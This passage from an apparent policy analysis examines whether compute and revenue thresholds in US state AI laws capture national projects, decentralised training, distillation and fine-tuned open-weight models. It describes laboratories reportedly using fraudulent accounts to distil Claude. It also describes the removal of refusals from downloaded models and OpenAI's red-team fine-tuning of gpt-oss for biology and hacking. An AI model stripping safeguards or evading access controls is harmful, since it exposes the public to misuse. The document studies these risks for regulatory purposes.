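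South Korea's national competition, launched in June 2025, aimed from the start for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026, the start-up Motif Technologies had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was the best result from any country outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). That score would meet the 95% target only if the leading model scored no more than 49.

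The ministry then eliminated Motif because experts and users gave 60% of the marks, and Motif's model did worse on usability. The three surviving teams had scored 37, 35 and 31 on the index (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). So the programme now supports models that are weaker than Motif's, at least on benchmarks.

Each remaining team gets about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of 2026. An Se-jun (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* an official estimate of 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months' rental. Even if a team used the chips for one run for the full six months, they would do about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier for a B200, which is a seventh of the American threshold.

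The companies told the ministry that they could not reach the frontier this way, so the government plans to start a second project in 2027 that pools resources. It would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) as a shareholder, possibly in a new joint company. It would spend 3.9 trillion won of that on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private partners must match the state's investment, which equals about a month of Anthropic's spending on computing at its 2026 rate.

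Some of the Korean teams would meet California's $500 million revenue test and others would not. LG and SK Telecom have group revenues far above that level, but Upstage is a start-up. A new joint company would have billions in state capital but almost no sales at first. If one of the large groups controlled it, that group's revenue would count too.

### Planned public computing

Public supercomputers are growing quickly. The next table shows how long a run of 10^26 FLOP would take on each one, using the whole machine. The estimates use the earlier H100 rate for the GH200 and the B200 rate for all Blackwell chips. Vera Rubin chips have an assumed rate of 1.6 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second, because Nvidia's specifications put them at about four times the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

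| Machine or project | Chips | Status | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | Running | 270 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 GH200 | Running | 120 days |
| Equinox, Argonne National Laboratory, US | 10,000 Blackwell | Announced October 2025 for 2026 | 130 days |
| South Korea's frontier project | 10,000 Vera Rubin | Planned from 2027 | 72 days |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell | Announced October 2025 | 13 days |
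| Each EU "AI gigafactory" | About 100,000 advanced chips | Planned; four or five sites | 13 days if Blackwell |

The times for Alps and JUPITER are optimistic. Training Apertus achieved about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, and at that rate the Swiss would need all of Alps for nearly a year. No operator of a public machine gives one project the whole machine for that long. A team with a tenth of JUPITER would need more than three years.

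South Korea's project would remove that obstacle, because it buys chips for a single purpose. Solstice or a gigafactory could fit a frontier run into a few weeks between other jobs. Governments could then pass the legal threshold, but they would still trail the leading companies. Grok 3 probably passed it in February 2025, and a Korean model of that size would arrive at least two years later. The Korean model might still be more capable, since methods have improved. The new money also doesn't solve the shortage of experienced staff.

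### Government laboratories, secret programmes and universities

American military and intelligence agencies are funded by taxes, but a lower revenue threshold would not bring them under the state laws. The New York and Illinois laws cover only nongovernmental organisations, and the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal agencies unless Congress consents. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

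National laboratories are a harder case because private contractors run most of them. UChicago Argonne LLC, for example, operates Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois for the Department of Energy on a budget of more than $1 billion a year. If the company trained a frontier model on Solstice, Illinois could argue that it was a nongovernmental developer with over $500 million in revenue. The department could respond by citing *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), in which a federal appeals court stopped California from imposing its own clean-up rules on a federal contractor at a contaminated nuclear site. It is unclear how a court would treat an AI model.

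Public records mostly show agencies buying models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That year Los Alamos National Laboratory also installed an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. In 2024, researchers linked to China's military described a chatbot they had built on a small version of Meta's Llama.

This is weak evidence that no government has trained a large model in secret. The United States publishes only the total of its intelligence budget, which exceeds $100 billion a year, and a $190 million training run would take less than 0.2% of it. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run draw roughly 40 megawatts. Satellite images can show a building supplied with that much power, but not what its chips are computing.

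New York's exemptions for academic research and for Empire AI have mattered little so far. Empire AI's machines had only a few hundred Nvidia chips in 2025, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on them would take about ten years.

Marin, an open research project at the nonprofit Open Athena, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026 on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena plans to finish pre-training on 1 December (Open Athena, 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*). The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold. Marin's earlier models had used up to 10^23 FLOP, and the project has ten full-time staff (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

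It is unclear whether donated computing time would count towards the revenue test. American nonprofits report cash donations as revenue on their tax returns but leave out the donated use of equipment. By that standard, a charity given $600 million in cash would count as large, but one given computing time of the same value would not.

### Training over the internet

Groups without a data centre can pool machines in many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies spreading a training run across several of their own data centres. Those companies exceed the revenue threshold anyway, but the organisers of community runs usually have little revenue.

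In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and all the groups exchange their proposed changes to the model after every batch, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

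DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. Then the participants combine their results:

new model = old model − α × average of (old model − participant's model)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of everyone's copies. All participants download it and start the next round. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute would. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, training would take six times as much compute for the same result.

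Participants can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits, and carried the remainder over to the next round. This made the messages over 146 times smaller. In each round, up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s, trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results in 70 seconds. Anyone could join. A validator checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded the useful ones.

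| Completed run | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | How far below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,700 times |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 times |
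| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 times |

Pluralis-8B is the smallest of these models, but its training came closest to volunteers pooling their home computers. *Agora* (2026), unrelated to the legislation archive of the same name, reports that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as one on H100s in a data centre.

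The chat version of Covenant-72B answered 67.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 63.1% in the same comparison. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, three years before Covenant-72B.

Prime Intellect's later models are much stronger because they build on other companies' models. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines around the world generated practice answers to improve a model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because a machine can generate useful answers even when its copy of the model is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-3 started from a Z.ai base model and used up to 512 H200s (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*), but Epoch AI notes that this training was centralised.

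Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible and mainly doubts that anyone can gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its participants billions of dollars a year.

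The compute used in decentralised training has recently grown more slowly than the trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months earlier. This growth of a little under fivefold a year is about the same as the frontier's, and at that rate decentralised training would never catch up. Lidin and colleagues' batch sizes and timings imply about 8 × 10^16 useful FLOP per second with 20 participants. The same network would need 40 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require about 2,900 such participants, and more to make up for the lost efficiency.

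If someone assembled such a network, the state laws would probably treat whoever launched the training run as the frontier developer. It is less clear how the laws would treat the thousands of people who supplied the chips, some anonymous and many abroad.

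## Distillation from stronger models

A network of volunteers would need decades to train a frontier model from scratch. A developer with few chips can get further by distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher is a commercial model, its owner has already paid for the expensive research, and the student's developer pays only for the teacher's answers and a fairly small amount of training.

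### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects a large set of questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and has the teacher answer each one, often several times. Software or another model checks the answers and discards those that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains the student to reproduce the rest. A reasoning model's answers often include a reasoning trace, the working the model writes out before its final answer.

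A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, and then picks one. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and everything else the remaining 4%. A developer who can see all these probabilities can train the student to match them by minimising

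loss = sum over positions t and tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at that position and q(v) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree everywhere.

Customers of a paid interface usually see only the text. They can train the student to imitate the tokens the teacher actually wrote:

loss = − sum over positions t of log q(y_t)

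Here y_t is the teacher's token at position t. The student learns that "Canberra" came next, but not how probable the teacher considered "Sydney". Over a very large number of unfiltered answers, both losses lead to the same student, because the teacher writes each token about as often as its probabilities predict. Text alone is a noisier version of the same information, so the student needs more text.

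Users of closed models can send prompts but can't intervene while the model is writing, as *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) notes. Several companies also hide the full reasoning trace and show only a summary. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but *CoT-Proxy* (2026) found that visible answers and summaries are still enough to teach a student model how a closed model handles long tasks.

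### DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. The largest of the six is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that its final training run cost less than $1,000.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the project, gives enough detail to check this. The training set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About 600,000 were reasoning examples that DeepSeek generated with an intermediate version of R1 and kept because their answers were correct. The rest covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. DeepSeek trained the student on the whole set two or three times. By the six-FLOP rule, each pass took 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 4.3 billion), so the run took 3.6 to 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At the earlier rate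 of 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour and $2 an hour, that costs $5,000 to $7,500.

Appenzeller and Perault's figure was therefore at least five times too low, but their point survives, as the costs of the earlier steps show.

| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Training the student | $5,000 to $7,500 |
| Creating the examples | $10,000 |
| Training R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 | $284,000 |
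| Training DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million |
| Pre-training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the student's starting point | $9 million |
| All related research at Meta and DeepSeek (Appenzeller and Perault's estimate) | Nearly $1 billion |

The Llama figure assumes 15 trillion tokens of training data and the same chip rate and price.

The next table compares the students with R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and another 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The scores are percentages from DeepSeek's tests.

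| Model | AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

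The 70B student reached 87% to 97% of its teacher's scores and scored far higher than GPT-4o, which had been one of the best models eight months earlier. About three-quarters of the training examples were in mathematics or programming and only about 1% were in science. The student's science score therefore suggests that some of the skill carries over to other subjects, though part of that score presumably comes from what Llama already knew. DeepSeek reported no results for the students on other kinds of work, such as writing.

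### Where students fall short

Early attempts gave good reason to doubt that imitating a stronger model transfers its capabilities. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, which copied ChatGPT's confident style, but the models had hardly improved at tasks unlike their training examples. Models seem to learn more from reasoning traces than from finished answers, because the traces contain the intermediate steps.

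*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers, a reasoning model and an ordinary one, by using each to train student models of under a billion parameters to summarise articles. The reasoning model's students scored 18.7 points higher than the same small model without distillation. The ordinary model's students scored only 0.6 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

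The better summaries were less faithful to their sources. On 22 short articles, the ordinary model's students scored 74 for faithfulness, the reasoning model's students scored 55, and a student of a much larger 120-billion-parameter system scored 36. The sample is small, but it suggests that a student can learn to write like a capable teacher without learning to recognize when it lacks the facts.

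A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reviews evidence that small models can struggle with the reasoning of very strong ones, and proposes a way to measure the problem. The experimenter shows the student the beginning of a correct solution and counts how often it reaches the right answer from there. If it rarely does, the solution probably relies on steps that the student can't follow. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* used a related idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. For each problem, the student trained on whichever of several teacher solutions was most predictable to it. This raised its scores by an average of 4 points over ordinary distillation.

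These experiments used very small student models. Labs such as MiniMax and Moonshot start from base models hundreds of times larger, which can probably learn from most of a leading model's output.

### What reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek made R1 by alternating imitation with reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each step. On AIME, the changes were as follows.

| Training of DeepSeek-V3's base model | AIME 2024 |
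|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9 |
| Imitation of a few thousand solutions, mostly adapted from R1-Zero | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning after that | 74.0 |
| Starting again, imitation of about 800,000 examples, mostly from the previous version | 78.1 |
| Further reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 |

R1-Zero had no teacher, and reinforcement learning alone raised its score from the base model's 15.6%. Imitation could not have done this, because no model at DeepSeek could yet provide such solutions. Once one could, imitation of enough filtered examples produced a model at least as good as the one that wrote them. (The contest has 30 questions, so 4 points is about one question.)

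When a good teacher model is available, imitating it also takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 920 examples, which took a few hours on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Reinforcement learning on a model of that size typically takes more than 64 such chips for over 48 hours, yet it produced a weaker model. Distillation also beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's 32B models. DeepSeek thinks reinforcement learning mostly draws out potential that a base model already has, which would explain why it helps a large base model more than a small one.

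A company that only imitates will therefore tend to stay near or below its teacher's level. One that imitates first and then uses reinforcement learning may surpass its teacher on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. This takes more computing power, but not necessarily much by industry standards. Training the final version of R1 took 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000.

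### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models to train its next chatbot, and so trying to "free-ride" on competitors' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had first raised the matter privately soon after R1's release. The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

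Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid such use.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities sought, according to Anthropic | Compared with the number of examples behind R1's students |
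|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers for reinforcement learning | A fifth |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | 4 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | 16 times |

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It cited technical records it had traced to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched to senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check them.

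*DeepSeek-R1* partly answers the older suspicion that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek writes that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not intentionally add such text in the last phase of pre-training. This denial covers only pre-training and only OpenAI, so it does not address Anthropic's accusation.

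Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and leading companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Anthropic's complaint is that the three laboratories broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic also warns that students are unlikely to keep a teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its examples include refusals or its developer trains it separately to refuse. However, a well-guarded teacher gives few dangerous answers to copy. The student mostly gains general skill in reasoning and programming, which it may apply to harmful tasks.

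In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios singled out China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, ASIS International reported. He warned that these actors could remove security protections from the copies and release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. The same month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in written testimony that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. He also described R1 as the product of a distillation attack, but DeepSeek's account contradicts this.

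### How much of China's progress this explains

Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of these Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Both claims are compatible with a large Chinese contribution, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the progress came from American models.

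Even if all 150,000 of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude had become training examples, they would amount to less than a fifth of the set that DeepSeek made with its own models for R1. R1-Zero's results also show that DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning without a teacher model. Claude may still have helped by grading answers, since good grading is scarce for tasks that software can't check.

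The case against MiniMax is stronger. Its thirteen million exchanges with Claude could supply all the data for a post-training programme in coding and tool use, the abilities Anthropic was best known for. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It found that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A competitor can therefore start copying a new ability almost as soon as customers can use it.

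Copying at this scale accounts for little of a model's earlier training. If each exchange is 5,000 tokens long, all 16 million come to about 80 billion tokens, around half a percent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A model learns far more from a token of a good solution than from a token of ordinary web text, but a laboratory still has to build or download a capable base model before the solutions are of much use.

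Both sides have an interest in how much distillation is thought to have helped. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips, and it presents the campaigns as a reason to keep the controls. The Chinese laboratories benefit if customers credit their engineers. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and the laboratories have no reason to publish such a test. Z.ai was not on Anthropic's list, yet four months later it had what was probably the best open-weight model. That weakens the view that large-scale copying of Claude was necessary, though Z.ai may have distilled other models, or Claude on a scale that Anthropic did not notice.

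Most likely, distillation shortened the lag in coding and tool use, perhaps by months, and mattered much less for pre-training and mathematical reasoning.

### New York's dropped clause

The original RAISE Act was the only one of the three state laws to mention distillation. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed this clause.

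The clause would have covered few low-revenue developers. DeepSeek's 70B student cost less than 1/600 of the clause's minimum, and its teacher did not qualify as a frontier model, which the act defined as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing. A developer that spent $6 million distilling a qualifying teacher would still have had no duties under the act unless it had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

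The definition of distillation was also narrow, covering only supervised learning that gave a smaller model abilities similar to those of a larger one. It left out reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. It would also have been hard to prove that a student was smaller than its teacher, because companies rarely disclose the size of closed models.

The clause mattered more for rich companies that distil their own flagship models. It could have brought a cheaper version under the act even if it took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Under the amended act, a student model below that threshold is not a frontier model, whoever made it.

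### Counting a student's compute

Like California's law, the amended text from the New York State Senate counts the computing used for a model's original training and later changes, but it does not mention the computing used to train a teacher model.

Suppose a start-up downloads a base model like Z.ai's GLM-5, which took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 40 billion parameters per token. The start-up then trains it twice on 13 million answers from a closed teacher model, each 5,000 tokens long. The teacher took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, like Grok 3, and uses 200 billion parameters per token. For each token, generating an answer takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training takes about six.

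| Computing counted | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up's own training run | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Original training of the base model | 7 × 10^24 | 7.03 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's work in writing the answers | 2.6 × 10^22 | 7.06 × 10^24 |
| Original training of the teacher | 4 × 10^26 | 4.07 × 10^26 |

The student exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts the teacher's training. Without that training, the total is about a fourteenth of the threshold. The start-up's training run would cost about $43,000 at $2 a chip-hour. The teacher's answers would cost about $1 million at $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good commercial model in 2025.

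Casper and colleagues propose counting the computing used to produce purchased answers, estimated from market prices if the buyer can't find out how much the seller used. They also recommend a separate cost threshold, since auditors can check what a developer paid. But purchased answers take so little computing that counting it would barely change the total here, and $1 million is far below any spending threshold that lawmakers have adopted.

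If a law counted the teacher's training as part of the student's, someone who fine-tuned a small model on a hundred of the teacher's answers would become a frontier developer. So might anyone who trained on web pages containing a chatbot's writing, as DeepSeek says it did. Such a law would need to set a minimum amount of distillation or require a test of what the student model can do. The Center for Data Innovation favours a definition based on capabilities, partly because distilled models inherit much of a larger model's behaviour without a large training run.

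Under the current state laws, the start-up has no duties, whatever its revenue.

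## Fine-tuning open-weight models and combining them into systems

The start-up that copied a closed model's answers began by downloading an open-weight model, and training that original model took almost all the computing behind the start-up's product. Other organisations can also start with an open-weight model and improve it without using a closed model's answers. They can fine-tune it for one field, put a scaffold around it, or let it use more computing on each question.

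### From a download to a commercial product

Running a very large model costs money even when downloading it is free. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has just over a trillion parameters, so its weights take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Eight Nvidia B200 chips have enough memory to hold them. Renting all eight costs about $50 an hour, or $36,000 for a month of continuous use, at the median posted price for August 2026.

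Light fine-tuning costs less than that. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by the six-FLOP rule, training it on a billion tokens of specialist text takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That much compute costs less than $400 on H100s at the October price. Small jobs waste more of the chips' time, so the actual cost may be closer to a few thousand dollars. Staff are likely to cost more than chips. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that open weights replace service fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking.

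Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, went much further. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company picked Kimi K2.5 after internal tests, trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The resulting model scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software bugs. Cursor calls that score comparable to those of the best systems.

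Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. After a developer found the name in Cursor's interface, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the model's training compute and Cursor's own training for the rest (Particle.news, *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*). Moonshot responded that Cursor had access through "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

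Robinson's fraction gives a rough estimate of the cost. Moonshot has described about 30 trillion tokens of training for K2.5, which works out to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of the compute behind Cursor's model, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $34 million at the B200 rate and price used above. Cursor used newer chips and faster, less precise arithmetic, which would lower the cost, but reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, which would raise it. The whole model took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the American threshold.

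Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights and ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement says the company is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. That training run would probably exceed 10^26 FLOP. Press reports put Cursor's revenue run rate above $1 billion in late 2025, so it is not a low-revenue developer, but several start-ups with almost no sales have raised enough money to do what it did with Composer 2.

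Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model, gives an idea of how expensive the later stages of training have become. Reflection trained its own base model, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is about 7 million chip-hours, worth $44 million to $67 million at the B200 prices of August and November. Pre-training lasted about 22 days and, if it used the roughly 6,000 chips that Reflection mentions, took less than half as many chip-hours. Reflection saw no sign that the gains from more reinforcement learning were levelling off.

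A company that wants the best coding model may therefore spend more on improving a base model than it cost to train that base. But anyone who downloads Beam gets the results of both stages for free.

### Safeguards after release

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that sell access can also monitor customers and close accounts. A determined user who downloads a model can remove its refusals and is not subject to monitoring or account closure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that a developer cannot undo the release, because people can copy the weights and run them on private machines.

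Z.ai agrees with much of this. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a guide to the risks of such releases, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The guide divides the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. Only the stronger groups can do much with the largest models, because modifying them takes substantial computing and expertise. However, a professional team can publish its modified copy, and ordinary users then need no skill to get it. A company can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

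The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI reports that, in joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was over ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. OpenAI tried a weaker version, roughly halving several sets of biology data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but the model did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the data on a subject probably leaves enough for a model to learn most of it. Tse and colleagues point out that even thorough filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies.

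### OpenAI's worst-case test

If users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer has to judge the model by what it could do without them and after further training. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not train such a model from scratch. That is a large budget for further training, given that OpenAI put the original training at 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

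The team first made a version that almost never refused. It then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software to train one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from student and other competitions. It compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3. It also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

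| Test | Result of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level with o3 on average; 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | None completed without hints, the same as o3 |

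Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity because the original model had refused many of the biology questions but none of the cybersecurity tasks, and because the fine-tuned model could find useful biology facts with the browser. In cybersecurity, the version trained on puzzles did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. A base model that is better at long tasks of any kind would probably be better at hacking too, without any special training.

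OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The margin may have been small, because the fine-tuned model was close to o3 in biology and OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High a month earlier.

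Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. They also used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets. OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing, which could have biased the results, but few outsiders could have afforded the test, and the company published some unflattering results. The scores are for an open model from August 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

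### Later assessments and the moving baseline

Other developers have since published safety assessments of their own open models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested a programming model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and its ability to design experiments, and concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. Governments have also begun to test models before their weights are released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot launched on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July.

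Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Beam answered 61% correctly, the highest score, though four other models were within about a point. The reference score for human experts was 31%. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because it judged that the release did not materially change the threat compared with similar open models.

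That is a defensible way to judge a single release, because adding a model makes little difference if an equally capable one is already available. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in capability could add up to a dangerous level even if no developer makes a large one. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

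Reflection also ran the biology tests with each model's recommended settings, whereas OpenAI had tried to get the most capability it could out of gpt-oss. Reflection's results are therefore better evidence of what ordinary users could do than of what a well-funded team could do. Its finding that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests is also better evidence about ordinary use, since a modified copy might refuse none.

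### Scaffolds and more computing per question

Users can also get more from a model without changing its weights. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such improvements. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP scores 60% on a test, and 70% with a new technique. If a model without the technique would need C′ FLOP of training to score 70%, then

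compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' published results, and their estimates are often lower bounds.

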